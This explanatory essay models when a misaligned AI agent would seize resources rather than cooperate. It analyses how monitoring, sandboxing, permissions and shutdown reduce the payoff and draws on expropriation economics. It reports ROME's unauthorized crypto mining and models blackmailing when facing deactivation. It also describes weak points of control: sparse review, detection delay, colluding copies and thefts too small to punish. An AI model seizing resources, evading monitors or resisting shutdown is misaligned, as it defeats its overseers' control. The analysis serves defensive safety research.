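# How control measures limit what an AI system could gain by seizing resources

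## The choice between cooperating and seizing, and what each control changes

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run programs, edit files, send messages or spend money without a person approving every step. Companies use agents mostly for software work. To do that work, an agent needs valuable resources such as computing power, passwords and other people's data, and it can usually reach more of these than anyone intended.

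A developer worried about what an AI agent could seize can try to shape what the agent wants, or limit what it could get if it wanted the wrong things. Researchers call the second approach AI control. Control measures include reviewing the agent's actions, isolating its computing environment, narrowing its access rights and being able to switch the model off quickly. An agent whose goals differ from its developer's may still do its job if the job is worth more to it than whatever it could seize, and control measures are meant to reduce what it could seize.

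An AI agent has already seized resources on a small scale. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on an agent named ROME, reports that early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about traffic from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then checked its logs and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which ROME was calling tools and running code. The agent had diverted graphics processors meant for its training to mining, though no prompt had asked for this and the tasks did not require it. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reported that alarms went off and ROME's activity stopped.

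The paper describes the mining as one of the "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which doesn't settle whether ROME considered its options. A more deliberate agent in the same position would have had to choose between cooperating and seizing resources.

### Expropriation and exit

An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with those of its developer or of people generally. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers the extreme case of an AI that puts zero weight on human welfare. A much milder conflict can also raise the problem. For example, an agent might do its work well but prefer to use the computers for a purpose of its own. Words like "goal" and "prefer" need not imply an inner life. This section uses them as Mohseni (2026) does in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, to summarize what a system reliably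 does.

For such an AI, cooperation means continuing to work within its authorized role. It can stop cooperating through exit, which means leaving the relationship or refusing to work, or through expropriation, which means taking control of resources or authority that belong to others. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the philosopher Carlsmith compares this to the choice of an employee who considers stealing from her company by breaking into its payment system. She could also resign, but then she would get what she could earn elsewhere rather than the company's money.

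The difference between expropriation and exit matters more as an AI becomes more capable. Mohseni defines capability as the amount of its goal that an AI achieves per unit of resources. On that definition, an AI that becomes twice as capable gets twice as much from the same stolen server, so its gain from expropriation doubles. An AI that leaves without hardware, money or any legal standing has no resources to use, so becoming more capable adds little to the value of exit.

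This holds only for an AI that cannot earn or build what it needs outside. If it could, better skills would make leaving more attractive too. Mohseni assumes that independence from humans rises with capability, which he motivates but does not derive. Higher capability alone does not tip an AI towards seizing. In his model, capability multiplies what the AI gains from cooperating and what it could get on its own by the same factor, so it drops out of the condition under which exchange can leave both sides better off. The risk of seizing arises when the value of what the AI could take rises faster than the value of what it gets for working. Mohseni likewise argues that giving AIs rights to own property and make contracts would support repeated trade only while further trade is worth more to the AI than defecting.

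Mohseni accepts that an AI with no need of humans could leave them alone if it could get what it wants without touching anything people have. But he argues that an AI with open-ended goals could outbid people for land, energy and materials, so people can lose without a fight. A more immediate problem arises inside a company, where an agent runs on its developer's machines and its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) are the developer's property. An agent that refuses a task has only exited, but copying its weights to an outside server also takes something from the developer, so it counts as expropriation.

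A developer can also grant an AI what Carlsmith calls "exit rights", a fair option to stay out of the developer's project altogether. An AI that prefers exit to cooperation will refuse or leave, and the developer will lose a worker. The rest of the comparison leaves out that case and covers when an AI that could go on working would seize resources instead.

### Putting numbers on the choice

For Carlsmith an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option beats its best non-rogue option, by its own standards. He divides the rogue option into success and failure, and asks how likely success is, how much the AI wants the power that success brings, how much it dislikes failure, and how it feels about what it must do along the way. Most of this fits into one line. The formula is this reference's own simplification and comes from no single paper:

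E = qV + (1 − q)(gT − L)

The symbols stand for the following.

- E is the expropriation payoff: what the AI expects, by its own goals, from an attempt at expropriation, failures included.
- q is the chance that nobody ever reverses the seizure.
- V is the value to the AI of a seizure that it keeps.
- g is what the AI gains per day from a seizure until shutdown.
- T is the holding time, the number of days between the seizure and the moment the AI loses what it seized.
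- L is any further loss to the AI when the developer stops it.

The value of cooperating, C, is what the AI expects from continuing in its authorized role. The AI cooperates if C is at least as large as E. All quantities except q and T are measured in units of the AI's own goals (g in those units per day), so the choice of unit is arbitrary and only the proportions matter.

The first term, qV, covers a seizure that lasts. The second covers a seizure that fails, and it need not be zero, because an agent that holds a cluster of processors for two days gets two days' use of them even if it then loses everything. L covers additional losses, especially sanctions, which are losses that others impose on the AI because it defected. Thompson's examples include fines, caps on electricity and computing, and the loss of internet access. L does not include the loss of the AI's job, because the AI already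 gives up C when it chooses to seize.

Suppose that cooperating is worth 10 units to an AI and that a permanent seizure would be worth 1,000, so V is 1,000. The AI has a 1 in 200 chance of keeping what it takes, so q is 0.005. It gains 1 unit a day while it holds the resources, the developer needs two days to recover them, and there is no sanction. Then qV is 5, failed attempts contribute 0.995 × 2 = 1.99, and E, the expected value of trying to seize, is 6.99. The AI cooperates because cooperating is worth about three units more. The small chance of a permanent seizure accounts for over 70 percent of E.

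| Change from the starting case | q | V | g | T | E | Cooperates at C = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 6.99 | Yes |
| Recovery takes six days | 0.005 | 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 10.97 | No |
| Half the chance of keeping the seizure | 0.0025 | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | about 4.5 | Yes |
| Half as much to take | 0.005 | 500 | 0.5 | 2 | about 3.5 | Yes |

Four more days of delay are enough to make the AI seize resources instead of cooperating, even if its goals, skill and odds of final success stay the same. The switch occurs at a total delay of just over five days. If the delay stays at two days, a higher q can also cause the switch. With L at zero, the two options are equal when q = (C − gT)/(V − gT), which is 8/998, or about 0.008. The AI therefore cooperates when q is one in 200 but seizes when q is one in 120.

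L is zero in the example partly for simplicity and partly because raising its value is problematic. Carlsmith distinguishes making rogue behavior unlikely to succeed from making its failure painful, and warns against relying on the second. He argues that AIs' interests may matter morally, and that a civilization that habitually exchanges threats with powerful agents risks very bad outcomes for itself. The controls that follow mostly change the other terms.

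### How monitoring, sandboxes, permissions and shutdown lower E

A cap is a limit that control measures place on the expropriation payoff. No single measure sets it.

Monitoring is review of an AI's actions or reasoning, by people or other AI systems, to detect unauthorized conduct. It lowers q, because a developer who notices a seizure early can often undo it before it becomes permanent, and it lowers T, because recovery cannot begin before someone notices. How much it lowers them depends on the share of actions reviewed and the number of actions the seizure takes. In *Controlling the options AIs have available*, a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith considers an AI that needs only five bad actions to escape while reviewers check one action in a thousand. The reviewers would miss all five actions 99.5 percent of the time. If escape took a thousand actions, the same rate of review would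 catch at least one of them about 63 percent of the time.

Delay after a problem is flagged is a separate weakness. Carlsmith imagines a review process that flags a problem promptly, but no human looks at the flag until the next morning. In the ROME case, the firewall alerts came early, but the violations recurred while the team worked out that its own agent was the cause. T runs until the AI loses what it took, so it includes all the time people spend on the wrong explanation.

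A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an AI's actions from affecting anything outside it. Carlsmith compares monitoring to a prison's guards and measures like sandboxing to its bars. A working sandbox lowers q, since the AI can't get out and the developer can wipe the environment and recover everything in it. It has much less effect on g, because even a contained agent can gain each day by misusing processors inside the sandbox, for as long as nobody looks.

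Limited permissions give an agent access only to the files, tools, accounts and money that its task needs. They lower both V and g because they reduce what the agent could take. In the example, halving V and g lowers E from 6.99 to about 3.5, a slightly larger drop than from halving q alone. Halving q as well lowers E to about 2.2, because the main term is the product of q and V and so falls to a quarter of its original value.

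Restricting permissions can also make cooperation less valuable to an agent, as the other controls can to a smaller degree. If the agent values its role partly because it can use the tools and accounts it works with, limiting access to them lowers C as well as E, and cooperation becomes safer only if E falls by more than C. In the example, C could drop from 10 to 4 and still exceed an E of 3.5. With a smaller starting margin, C might have no room to fall.

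Rapid shutdown means stopping a model's output or access soon after someone detects a problem. It lowers T directly. It should also lower q, because a seizure needs time to become irreversible, but the six-day case in the table holds q fixed. Suppose instead that each day of holding adds 0.0025 to q. Two days then give the original 0.005, and E is again 6.99. Six days give 0.015, and E rises to about 20.9, twice the value of cooperating. A one-day shutdown lowers E to about 3.5. Nobody knows whether q grows linearly with T, but if it grows at all, delay raises E by more than the table shows.

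Shutdown and monitoring depend on each other. If a developer can stop a model within minutes but takes a week to notice that it has seized resources, the model's holding time is a week.

All four measures act on E, but a developer can also raise C, which Carlsmith calls rewarding cooperation. If the developer in the six-day case raised C from 10 to 11, the AI would cooperate again, though by a very small margin. Carlsmith lists serious obstacles. The developer may not know what a misaligned AI wants, and the AI has to believe the offer. A sufficiently dominant AI could also take by force whatever the developer offered. He therefore expects rewards to be most useful with weaker, earlier systems, and he expects the same of restrictions on what an AI can do.

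### What kind of AI the formula fits

The formula describes an AI that compares outcomes, has beliefs about the controls around it and is risk-neutral, so it values a 1-in-200 chance of 1,000 units the same as 5 units for certain. Risk neutrality is doubtful, since *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that all twelve models tested were risk-averse.

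A system needs several traits to choose by comparing outcomes. Carlsmith's list of conditions for rogue behavior includes planning that drives what the AI does, enough consistency to carry out a plan, and enough awareness of its situation to see that a seizure is possible. The AI must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for the seized resources to be useful. An agent that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes, and cares about nothing later, gains little from extra computing power that would take an hour to obtain. V is close to zero for such an agent, however valuable the resources would be in the long run.

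The formula also leaves out what Carlsmith calls inhibition, an AI's dislike of the steps that a seizure would require. A strong aversion to lying, for example, would lower E because the AI would dislike the lying whether the seizure succeeded or failed. The formula therefore overestimates E for an AI with such aversions, which is safer than underestimating it.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether present systems choose this way. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different public policies or lives saved in different countries. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted the others about 94 percent of the time. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If a model won, a sponsor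 would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. If preferences worked as incentives, the models should have produced better work for the high-ranked outcomes. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the texts written for high-ranked outcomes 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons, so the models were capable of better work.

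That is evidence against treating a model's stated preferences as the C and V of the formula. It is weaker evidence against the formula itself, because writing a slightly better essay for a sponsor's cause is very different from deciding whether to take over a server. A model might respond to large stakes in its own situation while ignoring small ones in a prompt.

Beliefs about monitoring have affected models' behavior in at least one setting. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested three models in scenarios of a type in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail when they faced deactivation. The models' instructions stated a probability of audit, from zero up to 95 percent, and harmful behavior fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as that figure rose. The formula predicts a drop, since a higher chance of detection means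 a lower q and a shorter T, but the result does not prove that the models were making this calculation. Mentioning audits also implies that somebody disapproves of the conduct, and the models may respond to the disapproval. When told outright that the scenario was a test, Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three, behaved as well as it did under heavy monitoring, while Claude Opus 4 barely changed.

The same researchers tried naming consequences, such as layoffs among the engineers or the deactivation of other agents, and found no consistent effect. But those losses fall on others, so the result provides little evidence about L, a loss to the AI itself.

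Every term in E is the AI's own estimate and can be wrong. In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that an AI's view of its chances is at least decently calibrated. An AI that overrates its chances will attempt seizures that it would avoid if its estimates were accurate. Most of these attempts will fail, but the developer still has to deal with them, and they do some damage before T runs out. An AI that underrates its chances will cooperate even when the barrier is weak, until it corrects its estimate.

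The controls therefore have two separate jobs, and they are not equally good at both. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses a model of many agents, each responding to what the rest do, to study a July 2026 episode in which AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Its analysis suggests that agents who watch others attack for days without consequence would come to discount the risk of detection, so deterrence would weaken unless they sometimes saw attacks actually detected. Putting a target out of reach works whatever an agent believes. An agent that does not know the target is out of reach may still try for it, but will get nothing. Narrower access also reduces what an agent can take if it does not compare cooperating with seizing, as may have been the case with ROME, while a threat of detection gives such an agent no reason to stop.

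## How foreign investors and firms limit what a partner can seize

Economists studied the choice between cooperating and seizing long before AI agents became a concern. If a company builds a factory abroad, the local government can seize it, and if an entrepreneur explains the business to a new manager, the manager may use that knowledge to compete. If no court can reliably undo the damage, the company and the entrepreneur need self-enforcing cooperation, which lasts because each side prefers it to defecting.

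### A host government that could take everything

Thomas and Worrall (1994), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, model a multinational company that invests in a country whose government can expropriate it. They had circulated the model, with proofs and a worked example, in a 1990 working paper of the same title.

Each year the company decides how much to invest. The project's output then depends partly on luck, and the government decides how much of that output to keep. The government faces no legal penalty for keeping everything, but if it does, the company will never invest again. The government cannot run the project without the company's capital and expertise, so it gets nothing more after a seizure. In the basic version the capital wears out within the year, so the government can seize only that year's output.

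In slightly simplified notation, a risk-neutral government cooperates if

p + dW ≥ R(I)

Here p is the payment the government receives this year, and W is the value, at the start of next year, of everything it expects to receive from then on. R(I) is the output from an investment of I, and the government could seize all of that output. The discount factor d measures patience. If d is 0.9, a payment of 100 next year is worth 90 now.

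A host government that receives 20 a year and has a discount factor of 0.9 values continued cooperation at 20 + 18 + 16.2 and so on, which adds up to 20/(1 − 0.9), or 200. It would be better off making a one-time seizure worth 250, but not one worth 100. To restore cooperation, the investor can keep the assets within the government's reach below 200, or leave 250 exposed and pay more than 25 a year. A less patient host needs a tighter limit, because with a discount factor of 0.8 the same 20 a year is worth only 100.

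Nothing in this model can stop or reverse a seizure, so in the formula for E, q is 1 and E equals the value of what the host can take. Monitoring and rapid shutdown would not help the investor, but limiting exposure would.

The safe limit of 200 on exposed assets holds only if a seizure ends the relationship for good. Thomas and Worrall point out that both sides would gain by starting again afterwards, which weakens the threat of a permanent break. If the host expected a new deal worth 60 to begin next year, it would value that deal at 54 today, and the safe limit would fall from 200 to 146. In one of their examples, allowing for such a fresh start raises the discount factor needed to sustain efficient investment from 0.5 to about 0.71.

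### Why investment starts low and rises

Investment is efficient when one more unit would add one unit of expected output. But more investment also means more output to seize. The simplest remedy is to pay the host a constant share each year and to keep investment permanently low enough that the host is not tempted to seize the output.

Thomas and Worrall show that the investor can do better by delaying the payments. A risk-neutral host cares only about the total discounted value of what it will receive. At a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a promise of 100 in five years is worth 59 today and 90 when only a year remains. The promise costs the investor no more than an equivalent payment now, but it gives the host more to lose as the date approaches, so the investor can then safely leave more where the host could seize it.

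Their worked example has good and bad years with equal probability. A bad year produces nothing. A good year produces four times the square root of the amount invested, which makes 1 the efficient investment. With a discount factor of 7/8, their formulas give this path:

| Good years so far | Investment, as % of efficient level | Output in the next good year | Paid to host that year | Present value of later payments |
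|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 2.03 | 0 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 43 | 2.61 | 0 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 70 | 3.36 | 0.25 | 3.11 |
| 3 or more | 100 | 4.00 | 0.89 | 3.11 |

In every row the last two columns add up to the output, so the host gains nothing by seizing the output. Investment rises only after good years, because a bad year leaves nothing to seize, so the investor has no need to promise more. It takes six years on average to have three good ones.

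The low start is partly the investor's choice. It could invest the full amount from the first year if it promised the host payments worth 3.56 in total. By starting low, it needs to promise only 1.81, and its expected profit is 5.57 instead of 4.44. But the two sides together then get about 7.4 out of a possible 8, a loss of roughly 8 percent. So an owner can sometimes entrust the full amount to a partner who could take everything, if it is willing to share more of the proceeds.

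If the host is impatient, with a discount factor below 2/3, no arrangement in this example sustains efficient investment, however generous it is. At a discount factor of 5/8, investment starts at about 10 percent of the efficient level and levels off at 83 percent.

The investor's remaining profit falls as the host's claim grows. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon had described a similar shift, the "obsolescing bargain", in which a foreign company has a strong bargaining position before it builds and a weaker one after it has invested. In Thomas and Worrall's model, delayed payments alone cause the shift, even without sunk costs. The shift also limits how much payment the investor can delay. If the investor owes too much, it will prefer to leave rather than pay, and a host that foresees this will not wait for its money.

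### Seizures that happened anyway

In the model, nobody ever seizes anything because the investor always keeps the temptation to do so just low enough. Real governments did seize investments, and Thomas and Worrall cite a count of at least 1,535 firms that lost their holdings in 76 less developed countries between 1960 and 1976, through outright expropriation, forced sales and similar acts. They accept that politics drove many of these cases, such as those after the Cuban revolution, but think economic considerations largely explain many others.

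Governments also differ in how they respond to the threat of losing investment. In a political science thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Wellhausen (2012) points to extraordinary variation in how well countries honor their contracts with foreign firms. She contrasts this with the common view that fear of losing capital makes governments honor those contracts. An investor who decides how much to put at risk based on how a typical host government behaves will therefore sometimes risk too much.

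Companies have limited their exposure much as the theory suggests. Imperial Oil cancelled a Canadian tar sands project in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy program. When the project resumed, the plan was to build it in six stages. Chemical companies also built in stages, even where a single large plant would have been better engineering, so that they had something new to offer when a host government pressed them. Other companies split an operation across different countries, or chose technology that was hard to run without outside help. These measures reduce what the host can do with the property in its territory, even if they don't reduce the amount of property there.

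Sanctions worked less well. After Brazil nationalized a telephone company in 1962, the United States Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to governments that expropriated American property and did not meet their obligations within six months. The United States invoked it only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalized the fuel distribution facilities of three oil companies. Having lost its aid, Sri Lanka had nothing more to lose, so it nationalized virtually all the other petroleum marketing facilities. A sanction deters a partner only while the partner has something to lose, whereas keeping an asset out of reach protects it even after the relationship has broken down.

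### Managers who could leave with the business

*The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) studies the same problem inside a company. Instead of dealing with a single host government, the owner has to decide how many people to trust and with what. A young business often depends on one critical resource, such as a technique, an idea or a set of client relationships. Employees need access to it to do their jobs, but access also lets them steal it. The owner therefore has to make protecting the resource worth more to them than taking it.

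A manager with access can specialize by learning skills that are worth more with this firm's resource than anywhere else, or she can use what she has learned to set up as a rival. The same two economists argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that regulating access can motivate people better than giving them ownership. Access gives a person power mainly if she invests in the right way in using the resource, whereas ownership gives her power that depends less on what she does, and it can weaken her incentive to specialize.

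An example with invented numbers shows how rationing access works. A manager serves a quarter of a firm's clients. She expects a career there to be worth 40 to her, and she could leave with business worth 30, so she stays. If the owner introduced her to all the clients, she could leave with business worth 120. Knowing all of them might let her produce an extra 20 for the firm, but the owner would have to offer her another 80 to keep her, so the owner keeps the client list divided and gives up the extra 20.

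The restriction can loosen over time. Once she has specialized and her career at the firm is worth 70, the owner can safely introduce her to half the clients, who would be worth 60 to her as a rival. This resembles the rising investment in Thomas and Worrall's model, where a partner with more to lose can also safely be given access to more.

The threat of theft can also limit how many people a firm hires. Suppose the first manager adds 100 to output, the second 80, the third 60 and the fourth 40. If theft were impossible, each would work for 30 and the owner would hire all four. If each has access to something worth stealing and must be paid 50 to stay rather than steal it and leave, the owner hires only three. This loses the 10 that the fourth manager would have produced beyond what his time is worth elsewhere.

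Rajan and Zingales explain a firm's structure, growth and eventual size by how its owner responds to the threat. They predict that firms in industries that depend on physical capital will have large, steep hierarchies and promote by seniority. A factory is hard to carry off, so its owner can let many people work in it. Promotion by seniority works like a delayed payment, since an employee who leaves early gives up the better jobs that come later.

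In industries that depend on human capital, such as consulting or law, they predict flat hierarchies and up-or-out promotion, under which employees must be promoted within some years or leave. One plausible reason is that a firm cannot keep its methods from the people who use them every day, so after a few years it has to either give those people a larger share or dismiss them before they learn more.

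An AI agent that handles passwords, source code or model weights is more like the consultant than the factory worker, because it could take information. It can copy this information without removing the original, so the owner may not notice the theft.

### The price of a partner who never steals

Owners in both models protect themselves by giving up some output. The foreign investor builds too small a plant in the early years, and the entrepreneur hires too few managers or tells them too little. They lose this output even if nobody ever steals, so the limits are easy to mistake for excessive caution. If a host has seized nothing for ten years, it may have cooperated only because there was too little to take. An investor who instead concludes that the host was trustworthy all along might double the exposed assets.

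AI developers face the same trade-off when they restrict an agent's permissions. An agent with access to one code repository is less useful than one with access to all of them, and a good record with narrow access is weak evidence of how it would behave with wide access. Based on the models, developers may be able to ease the trade-off by increasing what the agent would lose by defecting and widening access only as that potential loss grows. A company or a manager stands to lose money or a career. A developer trying to give an AI something to lose would face the obstacles to rewarding cooperation that Carlsmith lists.

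### Where the comparison with AI is weak

In these models, the partner's ability to profit from a seizure changes slowly or not at all. The host government never learns to run the project by itself, and a manager takes years to learn a business, so an owner has time to reset the limits. In the example of the host that receives 20 a year, exposed assets worth 100 are safe because continuing is worth 200. If the host's gain from those same assets doubled every year while its payments stayed level, the limit would fail in the second year, even though the investor had exposed nothing new. An AI system's potential gain can jump in this way whenever a developer installs a more capable model with the old model's permissions.

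Human partners also have trouble using what they take. No court binds the host government, but it cannot operate the project it seizes. Thomas and Worrall note that if it could, even with inferior technology, its gain from seizing would rise by the value of what it could produce, which would tighten the limit on investment. A manager who leaves with a client list may face a lawsuit and has to compete with her old employer. An AI that copied its weights to outside computers would keep its skills and might be able to use the computers at once.

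Thomas and Worrall assume that the relationship between investor and host has no fixed end, because a host that knew which year was the last would seize the output in that year. The investor would foresee this and refuse to invest. Developers regularly replace AI models. A model that expects to be retired next month, and does not care what happens to its successors, has little future income to protect, however well the developer treats it today.

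Unlike a host government or a manager, an AI model can also run as thousands of copies at once, so limits set separately for each copy can be too loose. Suppose three copies share a goal, and continued cooperation by all three is worth 200 in total toward that goal. If each can reach assets worth 100, no copy gains by defecting alone, but together they could take 300. To prevent this, the developer would have to know that the copies might act together and keep the total value of the assets they can reach below 200.

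## Three models of an AI that can trade, steal or be shut down

The foreign investor in Thomas and Worrall's model can respond to a seizure only by refusing to invest again, whereas the owners in Thompson's model can retaliate. His AI wants zinc for making paperclips, and humans own the zinc. The AI can buy it at the market price, in exchange for money, effort or computing power, or it can steal it. If it steals, the humans can accept the loss, or they can use their own resources to take the zinc back and punish the AI. They can't take away its ability to steal.

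### A punishment that humans would carry out

The game can end in three ways. The symbols in the table are Thompson's, and the numbers are invented to show how the game works.

| Outcome | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff | Example (AI, humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI buys the zinc | E_a | E_h | 10, 20 |
| AI steals, humans do nothing | S_a | −H_h | 40, −30 |
| AI steals, humans punish it | −P_a | −C_h | −5, −12 |

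Thompson's notation conflicts with the notation used so far. His E_a is the payoff from honest trade, so it corresponds to C, the value of cooperating. His C_h is what humans lose by imposing the sanction.

Thompson assumes that S_a > E_a > −P_a. The AI would most like to steal the zinc and get away with it, but it would rather buy the zinc than steal it and be punished. To predict its choice, he works backwards from the humans' decision. After a theft, they punish only if −C_h > −H_h, meaning that their payoff is higher if they punish than if they tolerate the theft. In the example, these payoffs are −12 and −30, so they punish. The AI can foresee this, so it expects a payoff of −5 from stealing and 10 from buying, and it buys.

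Now suppose that punishing the AI would leave the humans 50 worse off, perhaps because they depend on its work, which would stop. They would rather lose the 30 than punish it. The AI can foresee this too, so it steals. A harsher penalty would not help, because a penalty of 5,000 deters no better than one of 5 if the AI expects that nobody will impose it.

Deterrence therefore works only if the sanction leaves the AI worse off than trading would and humans still want to impose it after the damage is done. The second condition fails for small thefts as well as for sanctions that hurt humans badly. If a theft lowers humans' payoff by only 8 and punishing it would lower their payoff by 12, they will let it go. Thompson accepts this and compares it to the way societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. But an AI that understood this could take the zinc in many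 lots, each too small to be worth punishing. Thompson's game has only one round, so it leaves out both this strategy and the obvious response, which is to punish a small theft at a loss to deter the next one.

Thompson's examples of sanctions include fines, limits on computing power and electricity, loss of internet access, and loss of a bond that the AI had posted for good behavior. Some of these sanctions do much more harm than others to the people imposing them. Cutting off an AI that answers a company's customers also interrupts service to those customers. Keeping a bond costs almost nothing, so the threat to keep it is easy to believe. A developer can also reduce its own losses from a sanction in advance, for example by having an older model ready to take over the work. Stopping the new model might then mean an hour of slower service instead of a week's lost revenue, which gives the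 new model more reason to expect that the developer would do it.

Thompson's two cases are extremes of the formula for E, the expropriation payoff. If humans punish the theft, they also recover the zinc, so the AI has no chance of keeping it and no time to use it. E is then just the penalty, −L. If they do nothing, the AI keeps the zinc for certain and E equals V.

The humans in the game also notice every theft. If they noticed only half, the AI in the example would expect 17.5 from stealing, more than the 10 it gets from buying, and the penalty would have to rise from 5 to 20 to deter it. If they noticed three thefts in four, taking back the zinc would be enough to deter it without any penalty. Better monitoring can therefore replace harsher punishment, which is useful if Carlsmith is right to warn against relying on threats.

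### What remains if nobody can punish the AI

Thompson then considers AIs too strong for any government to punish. If several such AIs each control a territory, people can move to a rival, so each AI has a reason to take less. If a single AI controls everything, it still gains by leaving people enough to keep producing. Suppose it could take either 100 now and 10 a year afterwards, or 30 every year. Taking 30 every year is worth more to it if its annual discount factor is above about 0.78. If an AI has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on. A patient AI might then pay in advance for goods that don't exist yet, since it can't steal them.

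In Thompson's account, the very worst outcome occurs only if humans have no credible sanction and nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient. He expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has a long future ahead of it. This reasoning may not apply to a model whose developer plans to replace it soon.

These arguments are of limited use to a developer deciding what an agent may access. In Thompson's model, an AI that rules a territory or controls everything never compensates people for what it takes, and they are better off only in that they lose less. By the definition used here, such an AI has already expropriated them, and the only remaining question is how much it takes.

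### Why both sides attack under present law

Thompson's AI has something to pay with, but present AI systems own nothing, because the company that builds a system owns the system, its time and whatever it earns. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein ask how a capable misaligned AI would behave in that legal position.

The argument starts with the company, which has good reason to switch off or retrain even a mildly misaligned system. An AI that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 percent. This gives the AI a reason to resist, but it has to expect the police, the courts and perhaps the army to side with the company.

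Salib and Goldstein simplify this to a game between two players, humans and AIs, who can each attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack means shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means any strategy that would stop humans from pursuing their goals. Each side has reason to make its attack permanent so that the other cannot recover. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

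| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and humans face the same payoffs. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

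The sizes of the numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. The order assumes that a successful attacker gets resources the loser would have used, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that fighting destroys resources, and more of them if both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein call these assumptions reasonable but say that other games could describe the same situation.

It's doubtful that an agent in a good sandbox would gain by attacking. Suppose that control measures cut the AI's payoff from a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 2,500. It would then leave humans alone as long as they left it alone, because mutual peace would get it 3,000. But humans would still do better by attacking, and an AI that expects them to attack would get 1,000 by attacking too and zero by not attacking. Limiting what the AI can gain by seizing resources is therefore much less effective if it expects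 to get nothing by cooperating.

The same problem weakens sanctions. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that expects humans to shut it down anyway has no reason to fear shutdown as a punishment. In Thompson's notation, E_a has fallen to −P_a. Sri Lanka was in a similar position once the United States had withdrawn its aid.

Salib and Goldstein consider an obvious remedy, promising to treat AIs better. Suppose the law forbade companies to delete an AI but still let them use it mainly for human purposes. In their example, an AI that obeys under these conditions gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, so it now does better by obeying.

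That arrangement depends heavily on the numbers. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, which would leave humans with less than 2,999, and they could get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone. No division would be worthwhile for both.

The promise is also hard to believe. Humans could otherwise keep everything they promise the AI, so they are always tempted to break the promise. The temptation is greater if they expect the AI to become stronger later, because they would do better to move against it while they can.

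### How small trades raise the value of cooperating

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who injure them. Companies already have these rights. With them, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked.

A trade has an advantage over a promise of good treatment because both sides gain from it. In the paper's example, each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if there is no deal. Without a court to enforce the contract, a side that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets nothing, so neither side would risk dealing with the other. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

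Humans and AIs could not rely on one large contract never to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small trade, and the prospect of many more small trades gives each side something to lose by attacking. If each trade is worth 3, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack.

That count gives a trade in the distant future the same value as a trade today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed. This is true only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the attack. The discount also has to include the chance that someone shuts the AI down before the next trade, which could easily be more than 0.06 percent.

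Control measures make this condition much easier to meet by limiting what the AI could gain by attacking, so even a developer with little to offer can offer enough. If the AI could gain only 500 by attacking, instead of 5,000, 167 trades would be enough without discounting, and the AI could discount each trade by almost 0.6 percent and still prefer to keep trading.

Another of their examples leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each would expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each more than that. If the AI's chance of winning were one in ten, it would expect only 8 percent, and humans could avoid war with a much smaller offer.

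Even valuable trade does not guarantee peace. An AI that expects humans to keep trading will prefer to trade, but one that expects an attack still faces a choice between payoffs of 1,000 and zero. Peace and war are therefore both stable in this game, depending on what each side expects of the other. Salib and Goldstein favor granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, because humans would then be giving something up while they could still take what they wanted. They also cite evidence that trade goes with peace among people, including an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment gives the general idea some support, but those Israelis may have changed their minds about the other side, and the model requires an AI to keep the peace without any change of mind.

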